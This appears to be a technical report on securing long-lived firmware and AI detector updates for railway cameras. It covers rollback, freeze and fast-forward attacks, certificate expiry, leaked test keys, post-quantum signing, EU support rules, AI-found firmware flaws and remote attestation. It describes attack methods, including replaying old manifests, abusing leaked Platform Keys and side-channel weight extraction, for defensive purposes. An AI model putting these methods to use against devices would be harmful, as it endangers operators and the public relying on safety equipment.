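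The clock is a harder problem because the camera can't tell whether a timestamp file has expired without knowing the current time. If its clock restarts at the factory date, every file issued since then looks valid, and an attacker can keep replaying an old one to hide new updates indefinitely. The camera could save the time regularly and reject any earlier time, but an attacker could still replay any file that was current during the two missing years.

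The sequence number gives only partial protection here. If the camera last installed manifest 50, it will accept manifest 52, even if the current number is 57 and release 52 has a publicly known exploit. Tacchella and colleagues describe this attack and propose that the device report its new version number to the server after each update. That would alert the railway, but only after the camera had installed the vulnerable version. The attacker might also block the report, so the railway should investigate cameras that stop reporting.

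Uptane requires a secure source of time. The camera can send a random number to the depot's server, which signs that number together with the current time. An attacker can't reuse an old reply because it would contain the wrong number. For a single spare, it is simpler for a technician to install the current release by cable before taking the camera to its pole.

The extension by Moran and Takayama adds an expiry date to the manifest itself, but a device that doesn't support the extension must reject the whole manifest. A supplier that started using expiry dates in year 8 could therefore accidentally cut its older cameras off from updates.

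### Formal verification of update protocols

Researchers can check a protocol's design by describing it in a formal language and having a program search for any sequence of messages that breaks a stated rule. They usually assume an attacker can read, block, alter and invent messages but can't break the cryptography. They can also assume the attacker has some of the keys.

*A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework* (Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to Uptane with two verification programs, Kind 2 and Tamarin. The analysis found all five vulnerabilities that earlier researchers had reported, plus six new ones. The body that maintains the standard acknowledged the findings and suggested changes to the specification. Six new flaws is a lot for a design that many in the car industry regard as the de facto standard,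 and it suggests that a supplier's own unpublished protocol would have some too.

*Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) describes two other analyses. Boureanu modelled Uptane 2.0 under different degrees of compromise and also found several flaws. Kirk and colleagues turned the attacks from their model into tests and ran them on real hardware. The defenses held, but freeze and spoofing attacks became possible when an implementation left out protections such as expiry checks. A camera without a trusted clock can't reliably check expiry, even if its programmers included the check.

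Hagen and colleagues verified UniSUF, a newer framework for vehicle updates, using a program called ProVerif. One of them, Strandberg, works at Volvo and helped design UniSUF. They proved that, in their model, an attacker could not read secret data, substitute files or replay old updates. They did not mechanically prove liveness, the property that every update eventually finishes. The body of the paper explains that they argued for it from the design, although the abstract lists it among the verified results.

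The proof also makes assumptions that the railway can't take for granted. It assumes that every device starts with a genuine root certificate and has access to the correct time, which the spare camera from the storeroom would not have. It also assumes that an attacker can delay a message only for a limited period, so it doesn't cover an attacker who blocks updates for months.

The Trento researchers address a different question, which is whether the content of a correctly signed update is safe. They extend the SUIT manifest with an SBOM and a set of machine-checkable proofs about the new firmware, signed with a separate key. A thief would then have to compromise two signing processes. Tacchella and colleagues demonstrated three kinds of proof:

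- *Configuration correctness*: the settings obey stated rules, for example that two programs never share the same memory.
- *Control flow invariance*: the possible paths through the new program match those through the old one exactly.
- *Control flow preservation*: the old paths all remain, but the update may add new ones.

The researchers built a working prototype and tested it on applications from OP-TEE, an operating system for the protected part of a processor. The control flow proofs cover the paths a program can take, but not the values it tests for. The researchers give an example of two programs that have the same paths but respond differently to the same input, because each tests for a different number. An attacker could exploit this gap. The proofs would also not reveal a sabotaged detector, since the firmware follows the same paths whichever weights it loads.

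The SBOM check could block updates that improve security, because a device in this scheme rejects any update that contains a component with a known vulnerability. If firmware 4.3.0 fixed a severe flaw but still contained the old copy of zlib, the camera would refuse it and keep the severe flaw. A better rule would compare the new firmware with the installed version.

A sound protocol can still have a faulty implementation. According to Hagen and colleagues, Mukherjee and colleagues checked the code of an Uptane client running in a protected area of a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, assuming that the protected area and the server were trustworthy. Few suppliers are likely to check the code of every product this way, so the railway could at least ask for tests that replay old manifests and cut the power at each step of an update.

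### How old installed firmware is

Direct measurements of how quickly industrial devices install updates are scarce. Tacchella and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.06 million devices reachable from the public internet, whose firmware was on average 19.2 months old. This is the age of the installed version, not the delay in installing a new one. If a vendor last released firmware two years ago, a device's firmware counts as 24 months old even if the owner installed it on the day of release. The sample also leaves out devices on private networks, such as most railway equipment, whose owners may update them less often because they seem harder to reach.

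An average can also obscure long delays on a small number of devices. If 1,900 cameras install an update in a week and 100 take two years, the average delay is about 43 days, although no camera took close to 43 days. The railway can measure its own delays by recording when each release came out and when each camera reported installing it. It should look first at the slowest 5%, since an intruder needs only one vulnerable camera to get into the network.

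### Returning to a version that worked

Operators sometimes need to roll back an update because even genuine updates can break equipment, as a later section describes. If firmware 4.3.0 makes the cameras miss cracks at dusk, the railway will want to return to 4.2.0, but rollback protection appears to prevent this because the cameras reject lower sequence numbers.

In SUIT, however, the sequence number belongs to the manifest, not the firmware. The supplier can sign manifest 58, which lists firmware 4.2.0 and detector 3.1, and the cameras will install them because 58 is higher than 57. Similarly, a new targets list in TUF can offer an old file. The protection stops an attacker from replaying an old instruction, but the supplier can still issue a new instruction to install old software.

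This answers the objection only while the supplier is available and willing to sign. It also fails on devices that store a minimum firmware version in fuses, tiny links in the processor that the device can burn but never restore. If the camera has burned the fuse for 4.3.0, its boot code will reject 4.2.0 whatever the manifest contains. The supplier would have to rebuild the old code under a higher version number, producing a new file with a new hash. The older version may also be unable to read saved settings if 4.3.0 has converted them to a new format.

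Counters can also lock out genuine updates. Someone who had a stolen signing key for a day could sign a manifest with the highest possible sequence number, and the camera would then reject everything the supplier released afterwards. In TUF, this is known as a fast-forward attack. When the supplier replaces its timestamp or snapshot keys, TUF clients delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files, which resets the version numbers, but a counter stored in burned fuses can't be reset.

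The railway could depend less on the supplier if it held a key for choosing among releases the supplier has already signed, as the owner of an Uptane Director can. Someone who stole that key could reinstall releases with old flaws but could not install new malware. A simpler option is for the supplier to sign a return manifest with every release, so that manifest 58, which restores an earlier release, is ready the day manifest 57 comes out. The railway would have to keep manifest 58 offline, because anyone who obtained it could use it to restore the old flaws until the cameras had moved on to manifest 59.

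## Keys, certificates and vendor support that end before the device does

Only someone who holds a signing key that the camera accepts can issue an update, even one that just restores an old release. Most keys, certificates, algorithms and suppliers don't last as long as the camera.

Suppose the railway installs its cameras in January 2027 and plans to remove them in January 2047. The supplier offers five years of support and closes in 2041. The cameras' factory certificates depend on another certificate that is valid for ten years.

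| Year | What ends | Effect on the railway |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | The supplier's support period | Nobody has to fix newly found flaws |
| 2035 | US approval of today's common signature algorithms, under a draft plan | The update check relies on an outdated algorithm |
| 2037 | The ten-year certificate | Other systems may stop accepting the camera |
| 2041 | The supplier | Nobody can sign a repair |
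| 2047 | The camera's planned service | The railway removes it |

The closure is hypothetical but plausible. If a supplier has a 3% chance each year of closing or dropping the product, the chance that it still supports the product after 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. If the camera depends on four such suppliers and they fail independently, the chance that all four still provide support after 20 years is about 9%.

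A certificate's expiry date has an effect only when a program compares it with a clock and refuses to continue, so the consequences depend on which program checks the date.

### The 2011 Secure Boot certificates

Many industrial controllers, scanner consoles and depot servers are ordinary PCs inside. A PC's firmware keeps one list of trusted signers and another of forbidden boot programs. A Key Enrollment Key (KEK) authorizes changes to both lists. The Platform Key, which usually belongs to the hardware maker, authorizes changes to the KEK.

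Windows PCs long carried the same Microsoft certificates from 2011. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) gives the dates on which they expired:

- *June 24, 2026*: the KEK certificate.
- *June 27, 2026*: the certificate for other companies' boot programs and for the firmware on plug-in cards.
- *October 19, 2026*: the certificate for the Windows boot loader.

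A machine that missed the replacement certificates still starts, runs its applications and installs ordinary Windows updates, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). But it can't receive new versions of the Windows boot manager, changes to its lists of allowed and forbidden boot programs, or fixes for flaws in the boot process. If researchers find a signed boot program that lets attackers in, Microsoft can't add it to that machine's forbidden list.

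Reports from after the October date also say that machines with expired certificates still start but have weaker protection against new boot attacks (Maldonado, *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, 2026; Windows Forum, *How to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates*, 2026).

Older equipment is the most likely to have missed the change. Notebookcheck reports that Windows 10 machines outside Microsoft's extended update program do not get the new certificates. Some machines also need new firmware, which their maker may provide only during the support period. Eclypsium, which sells a tool for finding affected machines, gives the example of Dell's PowerEdge servers. The 14th to 16th generations received the firmware by the end of 2025, but the 12th and 13th will not receive it.

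Outdated certificates can also stop a controller from starting after a repair. Suppose a controller has received the 2023 certificates through Windows Update and uses a boot manager signed under them. If a technician replaces its motherboard with an old spare whose firmware trusts only the 2011 certificates, the spare rejects the newer boot manager and the controller doesn't start. Eclypsium warns of this problem and of similar trouble when someone clears the firmware settings. Microsoft provides a recovery program, but the technician may also need the recovery key for an encrypted disk. The railway should therefore update its spare boards while they are in storage.

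Another expiry in 2027 could do more damage because it affects the update service itself. According to Windows Forum's *Windows Update Certificate Expiry in 2027* (2026), machines that update directly from Microsoft may lose access to Windows Update if they don't have certain security updates by May 17 or June 19, 2027. A spare server kept switched off in a depot could miss the deadline.

### The Chromecast failure of March 2025

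Google's second-generation Chromecast and Chromecast Audio stream video and sound to televisions and speakers. On March 9, 2025, Google's apps began rejecting them as untrusted. Two days later, Google (2025) announced in its forum updates that it had identified the cause, but didn't name it.

Thomson reported in The Register that a certificate used to authenticate the Chromecast devices had expired after ten years, and there is good evidence for this. CyberInsider's *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices* describes a user who examined the repaired firmware and found only one significant change, a certificate with the same key and a new expiry date in 2045. Several owners also completed setup by turning their phone's clock back to before March 9, which would not have helped with a hardware or network fault.

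Accounts differ on which program rejected the devices. Cluley (2025), in *Chromecast chaos*, blamed Google's servers. Tom Hebb, a software engineer whom Thomson quotes, thought the Google Home app was enforcing the date. For setup, the clock trick supports Hebb's view because it changes only the phone.

Google began releasing fixed firmware on March 13. By then many owners had tried a factory reset, which erased the device's Wi-Fi settings. A reset device couldn't go online to download the fix, and the app couldn't set it up because of the expired certificate. Those owners had to wait for a new version of the app, which reached everyone on March 20.

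Google had discontinued the product line the year before, but it still had the keys, build tools and engineers to produce new firmware in just over two days. A supplier that had closed would have had none of these.

The railway's depot server might reject its cameras in the same way in 2037. If the railway controls that server's software, it can set the server to keep accepting the cameras' 2,000 known serial numbers. The supplier could also issue certificates that last longer. McAllister (2025), in *Addressing the Chromecast Certificate Expiration*, reports that many makers of consumer devices issue a single long-lived certificate. The standard certificate format reserves the date December 31, 9999 for certificates with no planned expiry. But with a long-lived certificate, a thief who copies the key from one camera can impersonate that camera until the railway blocks it.

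### Test keys in finished products

A key can also be unsafe from the day a product ships. Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) reported that hundreds of products used Platform Keys meant only for testing. American Megatrends (AMI), whose firmware many computer makers adapt, had supplied test keys with certificates labelled "DO NOT TRUST". It expected manufacturers to replace them, but some never did.

Someone with the private half of a Platform Key can install a new Key Exchange Key (KEK), use it to add a signer to the trusted list, and run any boot program while Secure Boot appears to be working. One of these private keys had leaked on GitHub in an encrypted file with a four-character password.

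Binarly, a firmware security company, found test keys in more than 10% of its collection of tens of thousands of firmware images. The affected releases dated from May 2012 to June 2024 and covered almost 900 devices. Binarly then let anyone upload firmware for checking. Pagani (2024), in *PKfail Two Months Later*, reported test keys in 791 of 10,095 uploaded images, including some from medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. That is 7.8% of the uploads, although Pagani gives 8.5% because he divides by the 9,304 safe images instead of the total. People who suspected a problem may have been more likely to upload their firmware, so neither percentage is a good estimate for all devices.

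Most of the test certificates had expired, apparently without any effect. Pagani's counts for individual keys total 777 images, and in 617 of them the certificate had expired. One certificate that expired in 2012 was in products still on the market in 2024. CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains that the firmware compares keys only with its own stored list and no automatic safeguard keeps a test key out of a finished product.

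Manufacturers can correct this because the Platform Key is in rewritable memory. Microsoft and its partners have released a tool for replacing it. By May 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found no test Platform Keys in devices released that year (*Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, 2025). Owners of older devices may have to replace the key themselves. Intel told CERT/CC that it no longer supported its products on the list.

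Leaked keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks the PC's firmware itself, are harder for the owner to replace because the factory burns a hash tied to the key into the hardware. A 2023 theft from the computer maker MSI exposed four of these keys, affecting 116 MSI devices. Matrosov and Pagani were still finding leaked Boot Guard keys in firmware released in 2025.

During acceptance testing, the railway could catch a test key by reading the public key from a few cameras and comparing it with the supplier's production key and published lists of test keys. This check can't detect a later leak of the private key, so the railway should also ask how the supplier would replace a leaked key.

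### Choosing a signature algorithm for 2047

A permanent key can become unsafe even if nobody steals it. The program that checks signatures is in the camera's read-only memory, so in 2027 the supplier has to choose an algorithm that will stay secure until 2047. Most devices use RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. With either type, someone with a large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key, then sign firmware for every camera that still trusted that key.

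An attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later if a quantum computer can break the encryption. A signature contains no secret to recover, but an attacker with such a computer could forge new signatures that a device would accept if it still trusted an old key. This risk is greatest for equipment with a long life.

NIST's draft transition plan of November 2024 would deprecate 2048-bit RSA and elliptic-curve keys of similar strength after 2030, and disallow all RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2035. The US National Security Agency (NSA) asked suppliers to prefer quantum-resistant signatures for firmware in national security systems by 2025, and to use only those by 2030. These dates don't bind most railways, but they will probably influence which algorithms chip makers build into their chips.

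Both agencies accept LMS and XMSS, which build signatures from a hash function, and ML-DSA, which relies on problems about high-dimensional grids called lattices. A common version of LMS works like this:

1. The signer picks a secret random string and hashes it 255 times in a row. The final result is public.
2. To sign a number d from 0 to 255, the signer reveals the string after d hashes.
3. The verifier hashes it another 255 − d times and checks that the result matches the public value.
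4. The hash of a firmware image is 32 bytes, each a number from 0 to 255, so the signer uses 32 of these chains.
5. A forger could hash further along a chain to sign a larger number, so the signer uses two more chains for a checksum that falls when any of the numbers rises.

Each set of 34 chains can safely sign only one file, because two signatures would reveal two points on most of the chains, and a forger could start from the earlier point on each. LMS therefore combines many one-time sets in a Merkle tree, the structure Sharif uses for training images. A tree of height 15 lets the supplier make 2¹⁵ = 32,768 signatures under one public key.

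The supplier must keep a reliable record, called the state, of which sets it has used. If an engineer restored the signing server from last week's backup, the server might use this week's sets again. NIST's 2020 standard for LMS and XMSS therefore requires the secret key to stay inside a hardware module that can't export it. But if the module breaks, its unused signatures are lost. A careful supplier would set up several modules at the start, each with its own tree, and use one top-level tree to sign the other trees' public keys.

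| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Signer must track state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve (P-256) | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | No |
| LMS, height 15 | 56 bytes | 1,612 bytes | Yes |
| XMSS, height 16 | 68 bytes | 2,692 bytes | Yes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | No |

Even the ML-DSA signature adds only 0.02% to a 24 MB firmware image, although it could be a burden for a small sensor with a few kilobytes of memory. How often the supplier signs matters more than these sizes. A few dozen firmware releases a year would take centuries to use up an LMS tree of height 15, but a server that re-signed a TUF timestamp every hour would exhaust it in less than four years.

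LMS therefore seems the better choice for the camera's boot code, which has to check hashes anyway and which nobody can correct after manufacture. ML-DSA suits frequent signing on a server, where the supplier can replace the algorithm later.

Mathematical progress could also weaken a scheme, and AI systems may speed that progress up. A faster method for lattice problems would threaten ML-DSA but not LMS or XMSS, which depend on the hash function. The method would also have to reduce the computation needed to forge a signature at the key sizes in use, and one proven faster for enormous inputs may not do so. The railway can prepare for this by asking for a processor with a second key slot for a different type of algorithm.

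### Support periods under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities throughout a stated support period and to tell buyers the month and year when it ends. The period must reflect how long people can reasonably expect to use the product, and it must be at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. The Act's preamble notes that industrial equipment often lasts much longer than five years.

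A supplier that sold a 20-year camera with five years of support would therefore have to justify the short support period. But the Act also lets the supplier consider how long other companies support the main components, and a chip maker may offer far less than 20 years. The railway should specify in its contract the date support ends. Separate EU rules apply to vehicles and medical devices.

Some of the manufacturer's duties continue after support ends. It must keep each security update available for at least ten years after issuing it, or until the support period ends if that is later. If it issues the camera's last update in 2031, it must keep that update available until at least 2041. The railway should save a copy, since a spare may need the update in 2045. The manufacturer must also keep the technical documentation for at least ten years after putting the product on the market.

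Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have also had to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They have 24 hours to warn the authorities and 72 hours to send more detail. Once a fix or workaround is available, they have 14 days to submit a final report. This duty covers products already on the market, and the Act does not limit it to the support period. A supplier that learned of attacks on its cameras in 2040 would still have to report them but would no longer have to fix the flaw. Most other duties apply only to products that go on the market or are substantially modified from December 2027 onward.

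A right to support is of little use if the supplier closes. Under the Act, a manufacturer that can't meet its obligations because it is shutting down must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. The preamble encourages manufacturers to consider releasing source code when support ends.

### AI and the flaws in old equipment

The study that Geller reported in November comes from the security company Forescout, whose researchers used Anthropic's Claude models to examine ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over a network. *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the team wrote 32 rules for finding suspicious code, then had AI agents judge whether an attacker could reach that code. The system then tried to run the software and trigger each flaw, with help from the researchers.

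The team had 312 candidate flaws after removing duplicates, and testing confirmed 99. Of these, 66 were new, and about half of the new ones were of high or critical severity. Siemens has found that some of its building controllers are affected. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the validation about 80. The models cost at most about $2,300, or $35 for each new flaw.

Forescout compares these 90 hours with roughly nine months of manual analysis in an earlier project. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI system's advantage, because it leaves out the time spent building the system and because seven of the ten stacks had already been part of the earlier research. Even so, an attacker could build a similar system once and use it on many products.

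Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source code on which most server firmware is based. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026), Google's AI system found the flaw in May and Anthropic's found it independently in September. Google's researchers used it to bypass Secure Boot in lab tests. The project merged a fix on October 15, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise's corrected firmware dates from mid-November. Anthropic expects the fix to take months to reach machines in use. Machines whose makers have stopped issuing firmware may never get it.

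Suppliers can use AI to find and fix flaws too, but on an unsupported device, known flaws accumulate. Suppose researchers find four serious flaws a year in the camera's components and the supplier takes three months to fix each. On average, one known flaw is open at any time. If support ends in 2032 and discovery continues at the same rate, 60 accumulate by 2047. If AI triples the rate, the supported camera has three open flaws on average, and the unsupported one has 180 by 2047. The real total would probably be lower, since firmware that nobody changes has a limited number of flaws left to find, and attackers couldn't reach many of them.

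Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that monthly vulnerability disclosures doubled in 2026, and that half of the flaws found by AI let an attacker run programs remotely. Researchers may direct their tools at such flaws first, so the share may be different among flaws not yet found.

### After the supplier stops signing

A contractor for the railway might also use AI to find a flaw in the camera's compiled firmware and write a fix, even without the source code. The fix would still need a valid signature, so the railway has to secure access to a signing key while the supplier is still in business.

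The supplier can deposit the source code, build tools and signing key in escrow with a third party. The contract states when the third party must release them, for example if the supplier closes or ends support. The railway should have someone rebuild the current firmware from the deposit every year or two, because a missing compiler is much easier to find while the supplier's engineers are still there.

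If a supplier uses the same signing key for every customer, releasing it from escrow to one railway would let that railway, or anyone who stole the key from it, sign firmware for all the others. The supplier can avoid this by using a separate key for each large customer's cameras. With LMS, the supplier also can't deposit a copy of the key, because the secret key has to stay inside its module. It would have to deposit a second module with its own tree.

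The supplier could instead transfer signing rights to the railway. Before closing, it would use the normal TUF procedure for changing keys to sign one last root file that replaced its own keys with the railway's. The supplier would never hand over its secret key and could then destroy it. The boot code would also have to accept the railway's key. If the only key hash is burned into the processor, the transfer works only if the factory left a spare slot for another. Without such arrangements, a bankruptcy administrator might sell the signing key with the company's other assets to a buyer the railway knows nothing about.

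A supplier might also release a final update that switches off signature checks. This takes little work and lets the owner install patched firmware, but anyone who can reach the device and connect a laptop could install firmware too. Switching off the checks may be reasonable for a music player but is a poor choice for a safety camera.

If nobody can sign a repair, the railway can isolate the cameras. Each camera only needs to send alerts and images to the depot and receive instructions from it. A small gateway beside the pole could encrypt this traffic with current algorithms and block everything else. The gateways would need replacing perhaps twice in a camera's lifetime, but that is easier than replacing 2,000 cameras.

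Isolating the cameras does not protect them from someone who opens one or from a technician's infected laptop. It also does not prevent images that come in through the lens from triggering flaws in the detector. The railway would need to keep checking what its unsupported cameras were running.

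## Remote attestation: proving what a device is running

The railway could ask each camera over the network which firmware it has, but an intruder who controls the camera's software can make it report any version number. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay) calls this the "Lying Endpoint" problem. Remote attestation avoids this problem by using a protected part of the device that the rest of the software can't change. That part signs a record of what the device has loaded.

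In remote attestation, the camera sends evidence to another computer, which evaluates it. The supplier writes a build attestation once, to describe how it made a file. In secure boot, the camera checks itself at startup, and nobody outside needs to see the result. Suppose an intruder reinstalls firmware 4.1.0, which has a known flaw, on a camera without rollback protection. The build attestation for 4.1.0 is genuine, and secure boot accepts the supplier's signature. But the camera's evidence contains the hash of 4.1.0, so the depot can see that the camera isn't running 4.3.0.

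### Roles and a sample exchange

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out the IETF's general design. Its main roles could fall to the following parties on the railway:

| Role | Task | On the railway |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The camera |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with what it expects | A server at the depot |
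| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The system that receives crack alerts |
| Endorser | Vouches that the device measures itself properly and protects its key | The supplier |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements of approved software | The supplier, and the railway for calibration files |

One exchange might go like this:

1. The alert system asks the verifier for a nonce, which is a random number for a single use, and passes it to camera 412.
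2. The protected part of the camera signs the nonce and its measurements with a key that never leaves the chip.
3. The camera returns this evidence to the alert system, which forwards it to the verifier.
4. The verifier checks the supplier's certificate for the camera's key, the signature and the nonce.
5. It compares each measurement with its reference value and sends back a signed result.
6. The alert system applies the railway's own rule. It might accept alerts from a camera with outdated firmware but have a person review them.

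In readable form, the evidence might contain:

```json
{
  "device": "railcam-0412",
  "nonce": "6e1f03b9...",
  "measurements": {
    "boot_code": "a90c17d4...",
    "firmware": "4be17a90...",
    "detector": "d2096cf3...",
    "calibration": "38fb5e21..."
  }
}
```

The nonce prevents an intruder from replaying last month's evidence. The verifier also has to check that the camera is one of the railway's 2,000, since any healthy camera of the same make could produce a valid signature and matching firmware hashes.

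### How a device measures itself

Tampered firmware could report the hash of a genuine copy, so each stage of the camera's startup sequence hashes the next stage before running it. Nothing measures the boot code that starts the sequence, so the verifier has to rely on the supplier's endorsement of that code.

Many computers record these hashes in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is a small security chip or a protected mode of the main processor. Software can't write directly to the TPM's platform configuration registers (PCRs). As Osborn and Challener (2013) explain, it can only send a measurement m, and the TPM then extends the register:

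PCR_new = H(PCR_old || m)

The symbol || means the TPM joins the two strings before hashing them. If the register starts at 0 and the camera loads firmware with hash f and then a detector with hash d, the register ends at H(H(0 || f) || d). Malware that starts later can extend the register again, but it can't restore the earlier value without restarting the camera. Loading the same files in a different order gives a different value.

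This relies on nobody being able to find two inputs with the same hash. The TPM 1.2 chips that Osborn and Challener describe use the hash function SHA-1, for which researchers published such a pair in 2017. Version 1.2 can't switch to another function, but version 2.0 can, according to the industry specification *Trusted Platform Module Library* (Trusted Computing Group, 2019). An industrial controller bought in 2012 may therefore keep an outdated attestation chip until someone replaces the board.

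A verifier can't tell from a register's final value which file changed, so the device also keeps a log of its measurements. The verifier recomputes the register from the log and checks the result against the signed value, which exposes any edits to the log. It can then look up each entry. Fedorkow and colleagues note that one register may combine thousands of measurements, and that by convention code and settings go into different registers. The cameras could then all have the same firmware register value even though each has a different calibration file.

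Small devices often have no TPM. DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), another design from the Trusted Computing Group, needs only a secret number U in the chip and some simple hardware that runs at every restart:

1. The hardware hashes the first layer of code, L₁, and computes a secret S₁ = KDF(U, H(L₁)). KDF is a key derivation function, which turns one secret and some other data into a new secret.
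2. The hardware blocks access to U until the next restart and passes S₁ to L₁.
3. L₁ hashes the next layer and computes S₂ = KDF(S₁, H(L₂)).
4. L₁ derives a signing key from S₁ and uses it to certify a key derived from S₂. The certificate includes H(L₂).
5. L₁ erases S₁ and starts L₂, which does the same for the layer above it.

If someone alters L₁, the hardware computes a different S₁, and the altered code can't use the key that the factory certified. The certificate contains the wrong hash if someone alters L₂. A genuine update to L₁ also changes S₁ and every secret after it, so suppliers have good reason to keep L₁ small and avoid changing it. If a bug leaked S₁, an attacker could certify false measurements for all the later layers.

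### Accelerators and sensors

These methods cover the code the main processor loads. The camera's accelerator may run its own firmware from its own memory, and Oesch and colleagues point out that measuring only the main processor gives no information about that firmware. In the RATS design, a device with several such parts is a composite device. Each part produces its own evidence, and one of them, the lead attester, collects the evidence and sends it to the verifier.

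The main processor can collect this evidence with SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard from the industry group DMTF. The processor and the component first agree on a protocol version and algorithms. The processor reads the component's certificates and sends a random number, which the component signs to prove that it holds the matching key. The processor then requests measurements, such as the hash of the component's firmware, and the component signs them together with another random number.

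The component needs its own key and enough computing power to sign. Many simple image sensors have neither, so the camera can only record the model number that the sensor reports, which a counterfeit can copy. Even a sensor that supports SPDM proves only its identity and firmware version, which would not reveal scratched glass or unusually noisy pixels. If the image data travels over an unprotected connection, someone could also leave the genuine sensor in place to answer queries while altering the pictures on their way to the processor.

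### Measuring the model and its use

To include the detector in the evidence, the firmware has to hash the model files before the runtime loads them and record the result as it does for code. The reference value must be the hash of the compiled file for that camera's chip. The alert threshold and calibration file need their own measurements.

This shows which detector the camera loaded, but not that a later alert came from it. Malware could leave the detector untouched and send fake results. Preventing this requires protecting the calculation itself, for example by running the detector in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated region of a processor that the rest of the system, including the operating system, can't read or change. Suppliers can also use a TEE to protect their models from theft, by releasing the decryption key only after a device passes attestation.

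TEEs on small chips have little memory, and putting a large program inside one adds code that may contain bugs. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, a paper from June, describe a way around both problems for microcontrollers with Arm's TrustZone-M. This technology divides a chip into a Secure World and a less trusted Normal World. Their system keeps the inference program and model in Normal World memory and has the Secure World control access to them:

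1. The Secure World checks the hash of the program and model, then locks the memory they occupy.
2. For each run, it checks a signed request and a counter, switches off interrupts, and unlocks the memory so the program can run.
3. The program reads the sensor itself, runs the model and returns the result.
4. The Secure World locks the memory again and signs the result together with the counter and the identities of the program and model.

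The signature is a proof of execution, which shows that the named program ran from start to finish on that device with the named model and produced that result. The person checking it doesn't need to see the image.

Kiri and colleagues built the system on a development board with a 110 MHz Cortex-M33 processor and 256 KB of working memory, using an image classifier of about 76 KB. The trusted code came to 1,523 lines, compared with 34,865 if the whole inference program had been in the Secure World. Each inference took 1,161.76 milliseconds, which was 0.83 milliseconds (0.07%) longer than without the protection. The researchers excluded the 230 milliseconds needed to sign the proof because the system used for comparison would also have to sign its results. With signing included, each inference takes about 20% longer than on a device that signs nothing.

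In a modest test, the team tried one attack of each type, including reading the protected memory and replaying an old request, and the system blocked them all. The guarantee assumes that the Secure World has no vulnerabilities, and a bug in the inference program could still produce a false result with a valid proof. The guarantee does not cover physical attacks, which are a real risk for a trackside camera.

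The railway's compiled detector is about 100 times larger than the classifier, and at 20 images per second the camera has 50 milliseconds for each. The camera's processor would be much faster than the test board's, but signing every image might still take too long. Signing only the alerts would save time but would not expose an intruder who suppresses them. Kiri and colleagues suggest processing several inputs in one run with a single proof. One signature for every 1,000 images would cover 50 seconds of operation, including the images in which the detector found nothing, and a gap in the counter would reveal a missing batch.

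### Weights that change on the device

Some defenses against theft make the model harder to measure. An attacker with a captured camera may be able to work out its weights by recording the chip's power use over many runs. Oesch and colleagues discuss making this harder by rearranging the weights at every restart without changing what the network computes. For example, a network may contain a unit that outputs max(0, wx), which the next layer multiplies by v. If the device doubles w and halves v, the result is the same:

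(v/2) × max(0, 2wx) = v × max(0, wx)

The device can also reorder the units. Either change gives the weights a new hash, so a plain hash check would reject a healthy camera after every restart. Oesch and colleagues propose checking the approved original and the program that transforms it, but they say that getting the whole combination to work is a research problem. The camera's 8-bit weights make this harder, because rounding may prevent the original and transformed versions from giving exactly the same results.

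This is one of several defenses that Oesch and colleagues compare. Their table of the main types, in simplified form, also lists what each leaves open:

| Defense | Main benefit | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Signed startup and updates, with rollback protection | Only approved versions run | An approved file may be malicious |
| TEE | Other software can't reach protected code and keys | Coverage of attached parts and resistance to physical attack vary |
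| Protected FPGA configuration | The circuit design stays secret and unaltered | Weights in separate memory need their own protection |
| Masking and hiding | Power use and radio emissions reveal less | The cost is high, and attackers may adapt |
| Different models on different devices | An attack on one device works less well on others | Devices may share keys or software flaws |
| Models tied to their hardware | A copied model doesn't work elsewhere | An attacker may imitate the model by querying it |
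| Attestation and monitoring | The operator has evidence of an approved state | Untested inputs and future behavior remain uncertain |
| Watermarks and fingerprints | The owner can prove theft or trace the source | A thief can still use the model privately |

Oesch and colleagues cite two attacks that exploited the physical gap in TEEs, CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, which broke TEEs from Arm and Intel by misusing the processor's own power controls. Research has also concentrated on theft. In a review of 71 papers from 2019 to 2025, Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that half of the proposed defenses for on-device models protected intellectual property, while about a quarter of the attacks targeted it. About a third of the attack papers concerned inputs designed to fool a model, but none of the reviewed defense papers addressed these.

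### Changes after the measurement

If an intruder exploits a flaw in the camera's network code three months after a restart and alters the program in memory, the files on the camera and the measurements it took at startup stay the same. When the verifier sends a new nonce, the camera signs the old measurements again and passes. Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous attestation of running software out of their design because it makes the problem much larger.

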